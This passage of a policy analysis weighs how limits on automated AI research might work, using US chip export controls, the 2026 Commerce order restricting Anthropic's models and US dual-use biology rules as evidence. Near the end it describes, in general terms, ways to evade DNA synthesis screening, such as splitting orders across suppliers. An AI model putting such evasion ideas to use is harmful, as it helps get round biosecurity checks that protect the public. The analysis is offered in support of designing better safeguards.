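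Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute, because the two camps make different assumptions about how AI research works and each can interpret the same data to fit its own. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking each camp in advance what would change its mind. For instance, someone who thinks σ is about 0.5 should give up that view if algorithms kept improving at three times their old rate while the computing available for experiments grew no faster than before. Someone who expects a take-off should become more doubtful if, with the same growth in computing, AI labour kept growing but the pace of algorithmic progress stayed flat.

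## Do numerical limits hold? Evidence from export controls

A legislature has to put numbers in the law whether it chooses one cutoff, several tiers or a sliding scale. Supporters of numerical limits point out that both companies and inspectors can check them. Critics reply that companies will design around any number and that advances in technology will soon make it obsolete. American export controls have tested these arguments for decades. They require a licence to sell the most powerful computers and chips to countries such as China, and they have usually used a number to define which products qualify.

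### Computer speed limits, 1992 to 2006

The export rules of the 1990s measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces changes in the speed above which an exporter needed a licence. From 1996 the limit varied by country, and the table's later rows show the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India.

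| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Between 1996 and 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. It had to rise for American companies to keep selling ordinary computers abroad. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporting many office computers would have required a licence under the 1996 limit.

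Whether these increases count as a failure depends on what the limit was for. If the aim was to keep the best machines at home, the limit had to rise as commercial computers got faster. But the computing needed to design a given weapon doesn't grow as computers improve. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. By 2002 a civilian buyer in China could import a machine almost 200 times as fast without a licence. Officials reportedly set the 2002 limit at 190,000 MTOPS because a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would reach that speed. Congress's audit agency complained that officials based such decisions on which computers were widely available, without assessing the effect on national security.

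AI research automation resembles the weapons designer's case. An AI system that can run a research programme can still do so when every competitor has one too. If a legislature raised a capability threshold whenever ordinary models reached it, the threshold would reflect what is widely available instead of what is dangerous.

Buyers could also get around the limit, wherever it was set, by linking uncontrolled computers into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. These clusters were harder to run than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a vendor's software would normally automate. But people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build them.

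By then few experts defended MTOPS as a measure. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but a defence law for 1998 required him to keep them. MTOPS stayed in use for five more years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls for the Commerce Department, adopted the replacement in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new formula, which 40 countries had agreed on, multiplies the speed of each processor by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole lists of numbers at once and were especially useful for military research, and 0.3 for other processors. The new limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second therefore allowed 2.5 trillion actual operations per second on ordinary processors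 but only 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

The formula counts only calculations with long, precise numbers. The old measure also counted calculations with short ones, which could double a cheap processor's score without making it any better at scientific work. Excluding short-number calculations was sensible at the time, but AI later came to run mostly on them, so the formula would have missed much of what makes an AI chip powerful. Regulators raised the new limit again in 2016, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

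### Chips designed to fit the limits

In October 2022 the Bureau set limits for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on

bits per number × trillions of operations per second.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 16 × 312 = 4,992. Its connection speed was exactly 600. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a connection speed of 400. It then cut the connection speed of its faster H100 from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800. The A800 and H800 were legal because the rule joined its conditions with "and", so Nvidia only had to avoid one of them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024,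 on 2,048 H800s.

A year later the Bureau changed the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials explained that some chips outside the limits were nearly as good for training AI as those inside. They removed connection speed, the measure around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips, as CSET, the Georgetown research centre, points out. They also renamed the processing score "total processing performance", or TPP, and defined it more precisely, because companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate it. And they added a second measure, performance density:

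TPP / chip area in square millimetres.

A chip is now in the most strictly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A second class covers weaker data-centre chips. A chip falls into this class if it has

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

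Nvidia's H200, for example, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so its TPP is 16 × 989.5 = 15,832. Nvidia could not lower this figure by quoting its 8-bit speed, because the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast and the product stays the same. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The H200 is far over both thresholds for the strictest class.

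The Bureau added the density limit to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the H200 into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800. But the density would still be 19.4, so each would still need a licence. If Nvidia divided it into ten, each would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not need a licence, but a buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

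Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the second class's threshold of 2,400 for low-density chips, and its density of 2.9 is just below the threshold of 3.2 for other chips. The density is low because the H20 is a full-sized chip with much of its processing capacity switched off, and the idle silicon still counts towards the area. If Nvidia had put the same working parts on a chip of 500 square millimetres, the density would have been 4.7 and the chip would have needed a licence. A laboratory could similarly lower a ratio based on workdays by adding data labellers to the count.

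| Chip | Connection speed (GB/s) | TPP | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 and H200 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The 2023 rule no longer measured connection speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. The rule didn't measure memory speed either, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which helps when a company runs a finished model for its users.

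### The rules as they now stand

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence after all for the H20 and any chip with similar memory or connection speed. In July it said it would grant the licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell even the H200 to China if it paid the government a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote this policy into a rule in January. Officials now consider applications from Chinese buyers case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 16 × 1,300 = 20,800, 1% below the TPP limit. The rule lists both chips as examples. Nvidia had designed its earlier chips for China to meet existing limits.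 This time, officials seem to have set the limits to allow particular chips, as they did with the Itanium server in 2002.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, targets these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to 757 H200s) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

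The rule adds together data centres that operate as a single network, so it addresses the clustering that defeated the limits of the 1990s. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. An operator might still spread these customers over unconnected facilities, but each facility would then be less useful for training a large model.

### The 25% rule for foreign products

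A foreign manufacturer may build American parts into its own product. Under the *de minimis* rule (from the Latin for "about trifles"), American export law covers the product if

value of controlled American content / value of the whole product × 100

is more than 25, or more than 10 for a few heavily restricted destinations such as Iran and North Korea. Content is controlled if it would need a licence to go to the same destination separately.

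Suppose a German company wants to sell China a machine for $1 million, including $270,000 of controlled American parts. Those parts make up 27% of the price, which is above the 25% limit, so American law covers the machine. The company could get down to 25% by raising the price to $1.08 million, by building in another $80,000 of German equipment, or by replacing $20,000 of the American parts with Japanese ones. If the price is in euros, an 8% rise in the euro would also bring the share down to 25%. None of these changes would make the machine much less useful to a foreign army.

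The regulations require fair market values, which prevents a company from inventing a price for a sale to its own subsidiary. But they can't prevent real changes in price or design. A machine's ratio also varies by destination, because different parts count for different countries. The German machine might be at 27% for China and 5% for Brazil.

The US government doesn't rely on this ratio where it sees the greatest danger. Its foreign direct product rules cover certain goods made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. The November rule on data centres has no *de minimis* level, so a restricted chip is still controlled after it is installed in an expensive foreign server.

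Even so, this percentage is easier to calculate than AI's share of research. Companies have invoices for parts, and both quantities are in the same unit, as in the EU's one-third guideline for modified models. A legislature could copy the approach by limiting the cost of AI agents to a percentage of all spending on research labour, human and artificial. But AI labour is so cheap that such a limit would allow a great deal of it. The invented laboratory spends $3 million a month on running agents and $10 million on staff, so at 23% it would comply with a 25% limit even though agents account for 76% of its workdays. If computing prices halved, the ratio would fall to 13% with no change in the work.

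### Controls that don't depend on a number

Export law has catch-all clauses, which cover products below the listed limits if they are meant for certain uses or users. For example, a seller who knows that a buyer will use a slow computer to design nuclear weapons needs a licence to export it. "Knowing" includes being aware that this use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by declining to ask questions.

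These clauses depend on finding out where a product ends up. In the 1990s, after the United States had refused to approve computer exports for nuclear purposes, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM machines and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Getting them moved to a commercial computing centre took two years of negotiations. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the machine went back to the United States that November. By January 2002 the US had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers.

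The Bureau can also write to a single company and tell it that a particular product needs a licence. This requires no new regulation, and Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that the government had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia had to stop selling its H20 chip there after receiving one in April 2025, even though it had stayed within the published limits, and it warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. A manufacturer that expects such letters has less reason to design a product 1% below a limit.

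### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent one of these letters to the AI developer Anthropic. The letter required the company to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from public access.

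The government was apparently worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* relays a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that other models on the market carried the same risks and that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Dean Ball called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on chips.

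About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On June 30 the department lifted the restrictions on both models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lawfare describes the episode as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. A January 2025 rule had put some models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, on the control list, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

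Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes Lutnick's second letter, in which he told Anthropic that its foreign employees no longer needed a licence to use Mythos 5. The original order had therefore restricted work inside the company. American law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so a power designed for shipments could keep many AI researchers from using a model in their own work. But the restriction depends on citizenship, so an all-American team could have used Mythos 5 to automate its research without a licence.

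The letter took effect much faster than a new regulation could have, but it gave other developers little idea of what might bring them a similar order. Just Security reported that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that some suspected a connection with an earlier dispute in which the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the order turned a supposedly voluntary testing framework into de facto licensing. Such letters are hard to design around because officials have discretion over them, but officials can also use that discretion against a company they dislike.

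### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit some exports and require permission for others. The prohibited exports include core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

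These entries depend on a model's training data or its users, so a developer couldn't avoid them by making the model slightly weaker. But somebody has to decide which data are sensitive and which technologies are "core", and exporters would probably have to ask the ministry.

The draft also distinguishes transferring a technology from providing access to it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it covers deploying a restricted model overseas but excludes use through a programming interface. A foreign laboratory could thus have a Chinese model do its research over the internet, but might need China's permission to run a copy on its own computers. The American order of June instead restricted access itself. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that some transfers already require advance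 registration, even though the list is only a draft.

### What made a limit harder to escape

Companies did design around the chip limits, as critics of numerical rules would expect, but the amount of performance they gave up varied a great deal. The H800 had all of the H100's processing speed for AI and 44% of its connection speed. The H20, designed for the 2023 rule, had only 15% of the H100's processing speed. Both chips complied with the published limits, but the 2023 rule forced Nvidia to sell one that was much weaker for training. Products will bunch just below any threshold, as French firms do at 49 employees, but the rule has largely worked if getting below it removes most of what makes the products dangerous.

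The 2023 rule was stronger partly because it joined its measures with "or" instead of "and". A chip with a high TPP needs a licence whatever its density, and one with a moderate TPP needs a licence if it is dense. More measures would also have helped the rule cover the H20, since Nvidia had made it strong in respects that the rule did not measure.

Fast revision helped as well. The H800 was outside the rules for less than a year, although that was long enough for DeepSeek to buy the chips it needed. The Bureau often puts a rule into force before asking for comments. It defended this practice in 2023, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after the Bureau filed it. By contrast, Congress wrote the computer limits of the 1990s into a statute, which made it hard to abandon a measure that the president thought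 meaningless.

However, an agency that can tighten a limit quickly can also loosen it quickly. Within nine months of requiring a licence for the H20, the government moved to allow sales to China of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful. The essay *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* attributes the approval to Nvidia's "relentless lobbying". A law on AI research could reduce this problem by letting the regulator tighten limits immediately but requiring it to publish its reasons and observe a waiting period before loosening them.

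Catch-all powers covered exports that the numerical limits did not, but they worked best as a supplement to those limits. Thousands of exporters could use the published limits to decide what to sell without consulting anyone, so the Bureau could reserve its letters for a few difficult cases.

### Inspecting a chip and inspecting a workflow

A chip is much easier to regulate than a research process. Its total processing performance is the same whoever owns it, and anyone with the right equipment can check it. Under the January 2026 rule, exporters to China must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chip. There is no equivalent test for a research process, and an outsider would need the company's internal records to calculate most measures of automation.

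Exports also give officials an obvious time to check, because one company sells a product to another and the product usually crosses a border. When a developer's agents run an experiment, there is no sale or shipment to check. Inspectors can look for a missing computer years later, but they can't work out who made a research decision unless somebody recorded it at the time.

Laboratories could also design around limits on automated research faster than Nvidia designed around limits on chips. Nvidia needed engineers and factories to produce each new version, while a laboratory can reassign a task from an agent to a person, or change who formally approves it, in an afternoon. Even a regulator that revised its limits every few months would struggle to keep up.

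Automated research is easier to control than exported chips in one respect. A government can order a domestic developer to stop using agents for research and check whether it has complied, but it can rarely recover a chip once a foreign buyer has it.

The closest equivalent to a chip limit would be a limit on the computing that a developer's agents use. The November rule already counts the TPP that data centres provide to certain customers, and a regulator could similarly count what a developer provides to its own research agents. If renting an H200 costs $2 an hour, the invented laboratory's $3 million a month pays for about 2,080 of them running continuously, or 33 million TPP, nearly three times the November limit for Chinese customers. The limit would count linked sites together, and moving tasks between people and agents on paper would not change the total. Auditors would still have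 to find out which chips were running research agents and which were serving the public.

Such a limit would also have to fall over time. If better algorithms make each chip 3.5 times as productive every year, a laboratory could do as much automated research on 9.4 million TPP next year as on 33 million this year. A regulator would need to cut the limit by more than 70% annually to keep the permitted amount of automation constant. By contrast, every change to the computer speed limit between 1992 and 2002 was an increase.

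## Can a rule act before the results are known? Evidence from dual-use biology

Researchers often can't tell what an experiment will produce until they have run it, whereas Nvidia knows how fast a chip is before selling it. A rule on dangerous research therefore has to rely on a forecast or require researchers to stop when a result surprises them. The United States has tried both for dual-use biology, which is research that could be used to harm people as well as protect them.

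### The ferret experiments

In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn whether it could evolve to do so, and which mutations health authorities should watch for. Critics worried about a laboratory accident or somebody copying the published method. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised papers.

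Fouchier's team gave the virus a few mutations and then passed it from ferret to ferret to let it adapt. Each round was much like the one before, and nobody could have known in advance which round, if any, would produce an airborne virus. AI research poses a similar problem if each new model is only slightly better at building the next.

### From a list of germs to a forecast of harm

The US government issued its first policy on such research on March 29, 2012. *Dual Use Research of Concern* (Patterson, 2012), which presented the policy to universities, used the H5N1 work as its case study. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the policy covered seven categories of experiments on 15 agents and toxins. Reviewers also had to judge whether the research could be "reasonably anticipated" to yield something that people could directly misapply, according to the *Dual Use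 Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. The policy therefore combined a list that anyone could check with a forecast that required expertise.

Federal agencies reviewed the projects they funded, and in 2014 a companion policy added a review by the researcher's own institution. HHS's reason was that institutions are the most familiar with the work in their laboratories, but institutions also have an interest in keeping their grants.

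The list included no coronaviruses, which was a serious gap. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties) on influenza viruses and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. The pause applied if researchers could reasonably anticipate that an experiment would make a virus more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals.

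HHS replaced the pause in December 2017 with a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are germs that could spread widely and cause severe disease in people, and that someone has made more contagious or more harmful. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, referred a project to HHS if it expected the work to create, transfer or use such a germ. HHS reviewed only projects that NIH referred.

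The 2024 policy merged these approaches into two categories. Category 1 covered research on a longer list of agents if people could misuse the results. Category 2 covered research expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and required a further review by the funding department. Both used the "reasonably anticipated" test, which the policy defined more carefully. Experts in the field had to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The outcome didn't have to be probable, but a highly unlikely one did not count, even if it was technically possible.

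Universities had prepared to apply the 2024 policy from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called the existing oversight insufficient. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but they took 441 days.

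| Rule | Research it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins | The institution, then the funding agency |
| 2014 pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | The funding agency |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | The funding agency, with a departmental review if it refers the project |
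| 2024 policy | Category 1: listed agents. Category 2: pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The institution and the funding agency, plus a departmental review for Category 2 |
| 2026 policy | Seven dangerous outcomes in any biological agent | The researcher and institution, then an independent body and the funding agency |

### The policy at the end of 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), has no list of agents. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent more contagious, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct germ. The seven outcomes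 are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy.

The three verbs apply at different times. "Seeks" applies to the researchers' aim and "has a substantial risk" to a forecast, so either can stop a project before it starts. "Achieves" applies to the result, so a project everybody thought harmless can become ineligible for funding partway through.

Research that only *could* lead to one of the outcomes goes to an independent review body, which checks that it does not meet the full definition. The researcher must declare in writing whether a proposal falls into either class. The institution's review committee, with at least five life scientists, then helps assess the risks and write a plan to avoid the prohibited outcomes. The independent body should give its recommendation within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. Since researchers might wrongly declare their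 work harmless, the independent body may audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year.

A project that changes midway has to go back through this process. If it starts to look potentially dangerous, the researcher should halt it, analyse the risks with the institution and inform the funding agency. If it may meet the full definition, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous research, even if it was unanticipated, can lose current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

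The policy is not yet fully in effect. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Trump's 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

The policy has two large exceptions. It doesn't ban privately funded research. A ban would require a new law, but institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report such work each year. The policy also allows purely computational research, including using software to design new germs, unless people or institutions in certain countries are involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) adds that a group of officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

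### Is "gain of function" too vague?

Taken literally, "gain of function" includes modifying bacteria to make insulin. Even some of the seven outcomes cover useful work. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test a vaccine, and this changes the range of species the virus infects.

The requirement of serious harm to society is supposed to exclude such work, but researchers have to predict how officials will apply it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall says the policy is meant to have a chilling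 effect on all research into infectious disease.

The suspension record gives this criticism some support. About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also paused some antibody research. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

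NIH replies that the policy brings clarity. Its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) emphasises that the government has explicitly prohibited dangerous gain-of-function research for the first time. The policy gives examples of serious harm, such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. It does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

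A precise list of pathogens would be inadequate. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. A list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet, and the 2012 list omitted coronaviruses, even though one had already caused the SARS outbreak. A test based on consequences can cover both.

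This reply justifies a vague trigger for review more than a vague trigger for a ban. If a researcher is unsure whether a project needs review, asking for one delays the project by at most a few months. But the border between reviewable and prohibited research depends on the phrase "substantial risk", which the policy doesn't define. A drafter could publish lists of experiments that never need review and experiments that always do, and use the broad definition only for the rest. Export law similarly has published limits for most products and a catch-all clause for unusual cases.

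### The EcoHealth condition

In May 2014 NIH gave EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, a grant to study how bat coronaviruses might infect people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did part of the work. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which the department prepared when it barred EcoHealth from federal funding, chronicles what followed in detail.

In May 2016, NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause on gain-of-function research covered its work. EcoHealth planned to build chimeric viruses, which combine parts of different coronaviruses. It replied that these were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop immediately if any of them grew faster than certain benchmarks. NIH decided that the pause did not apply, but it made the offer a condition of the grant. If a chimera grew more than ten times ("1 log") better than its "parental backbone strain",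 EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with these viruses and send the data to NIH and to the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee.

This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain forecast. EcoHealth could go ahead without proving its viruses were harmless, because the condition would apply if its prediction was wrong. But the condition's wording later changed.

| Grant notice | Growth compared with | What EcoHealth had to do above ten times |
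|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | The parental backbone strain | Stop and send the data |
| May 2017 | Condition left out by mistake | Not stated |
| June 2018 | "Wild type strains" | Notify NIH immediately; further work might need a departmental review |

EcoHealth's report on the year to May 2019 was due that September. NIH asked for it in July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted it on August 3, about 22 months late. NIH's reviewers found that one experiment had possibly produced a more than tenfold increase in viral activity. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the chimeric viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus. HHS found no evidence that EcoHealth had notified the responsible officials at the time.

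EcoHealth objected that NIH already had the data because its previous annual report had described the same experiment. NIH's experts concluded that the two reports more likely than not described different experiments. If EcoHealth was right, the experiment took place in the year when the grant notice lacked the condition, although HHS maintains that the condition still applied. The original laboratory notebooks might have settled the dispute, but they were in Wuhan and EcoHealth had no copies. NIH asked for them twice and EcoHealth forwarded the requests, but NIH never received the notebooks.

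NIH was also at fault, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). The audit, which covered three grants worth about $8 million, found that NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply with the condition and had failed to follow up on the missing report for nearly two years. NIH had also used its discretion not to refer the project for outside review under the 2017 framework. The auditors recommended checking whether staff followed the agency's policy of referring doubtful cases.

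The auditors relied on NIH's conclusion that EcoHealth should have reported the result immediately, and did not judge for themselves whether the virus had grown too fast. EcoHealth disputed NIH's conclusion and denied that the report was late, but the auditors had no evidence that it had fully uploaded the report in 2019. A staff report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) likewise found no support for EcoHealth's claim that NIH had blocked the submission. The auditors recommended that NIH define what it means by "immediate" notification, and the HHS Office of Inspector General still lists that recommendation as open.

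The sanctions came much later. NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant in August 2022, and HHS barred the institute from federal funding in September 2023. In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth, which said it strongly disagreed with the decision and would contest it, as KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group at center of Covid-19* reports. EcoHealth dismissed its president, Peter Daszak, in January 2025. Later that month HHS barred him and the organisation for five years.

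The case shows that a clear number is not enough to make a stop-and-report condition work. The threshold of ten was a smaller problem than the others, which were that nobody chased an overdue report, the baseline changed, and neither NIH nor EcoHealth held the relevant records. The case doesn't show that this research caused COVID-19. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have been its source.

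### How three small steps become a large one

A condition based on the "parental" strain has another weakness that prompt reporting would not fix. Suppose researchers use the fastest-growing virus from each round as the parent for the next, and growth triples every time.

| Round | Growth compared with the parent | Growth compared with the original virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 3 times |
| 2 | 3 times | 9 times |
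| 3 | 3 times | 27 times |

If the limit is ten times the parent's growth, the researchers never reach it. If it is ten times the growth of the original virus, they have to stop after the third round. More generally, if each round multiplies growth by *g* and the limit is *L*, a fixed baseline stops the work in the first round *n* for which

*g*ⁿ > *L*,

whereas a baseline that moves every round never stops it, as long as *g* is below *L*. Nobody has to be evading the rule for this to happen. Using the last result as the new starting point is how much of science works.

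From 2018, NIH used a comparison with natural strains, which do not change whenever the laboratory builds something new, but the plural "wild type strains" left open which strain to use. A chimera might grow 20 times better than the virus it came from but only four times better than the fastest natural strain, so whether the condition applied would depend on which comparison the laboratory chose. A fixed baseline therefore has to name the strain. It also has to specify how and when to measure growth, because a virus can be far ahead of the others on the second day of an infection and level with them a week later.

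If the baseline is permanently fixed, every experiment with the 27-fold virus after reviewers have approved it would exceed the limit, even if the experiment changed nothing important. A regulator could solve this by letting the baseline move, but only after a review. The approved virus would become the new reference point, and the next review would take place when growth passed 270 times the original. The danger could still increase, but it could rise more than tenfold without approval only in a single large jump, which measuring afterwards can't prevent.

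Forecasts have a similar problem. Suppose each of ten experiments has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous virus, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time dismisses each risk as unlikely. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰,

or about 40%. Reviewers therefore need to assess the whole research plan as well as its next step.

The 2026 policy partly avoids the baseline problem because its test is harm to society, which doesn't depend on how dangerous the previous virus was. But it gives no figure for how much more contagious an agent has to become. It is harder to evade in small steps than the EcoHealth condition, but also harder to apply consistently.

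### Splitting an order for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, but a buyer can split an order into pieces too short to be checked. Similarly, a chip buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that gene synthesis, though useful, could be misused. In the following years companies developed screening software and used it voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the White House made buying from screened sources a condition of federal life sciences funding (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

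A stricter policy replaced that framework on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). NIST, the federal standards agency, must approve their screening systems and will test them with simulated attacks. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

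The length limit used to be higher. NIST built its earlier test data from 200-letter fragments and has been preparing a new set with 50-letter fragments. Someone trying to evade screening would have to split a dangerous sequence of 2,000 letters into at least 11 pieces to stay below the old 200-letter limit, and at least 41 to stay below the new 50-letter one. Evasion therefore takes more work under the lower limit, but there are also more orders to screen, and a short piece is more likely to match a harmless relative of a dangerous germ.

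Lowering the limit doesn't eliminate the problem. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that a terrorist could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report).

A supplier can respond by pooling orders, which means checking whether a customer's purchases would together form a dangerous sequence. The eight years of records would make this possible even for purchases several months apart. But a supplier can't see what its competitors have sold to the same person. Pooling across companies would require a shared database or a common screening service, and customers may not want their designs in it. A customer could also order under several names, so pooling depends on how well suppliers check identities.

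The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. This is a stronger control than asking the owner to report, because the machine applies it before the DNA exists. However, 王 relays Gronvall's concern that many older machines are already in use and that the policy only encourages manufacturers to replace them or buy them back. She also notes that scientists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

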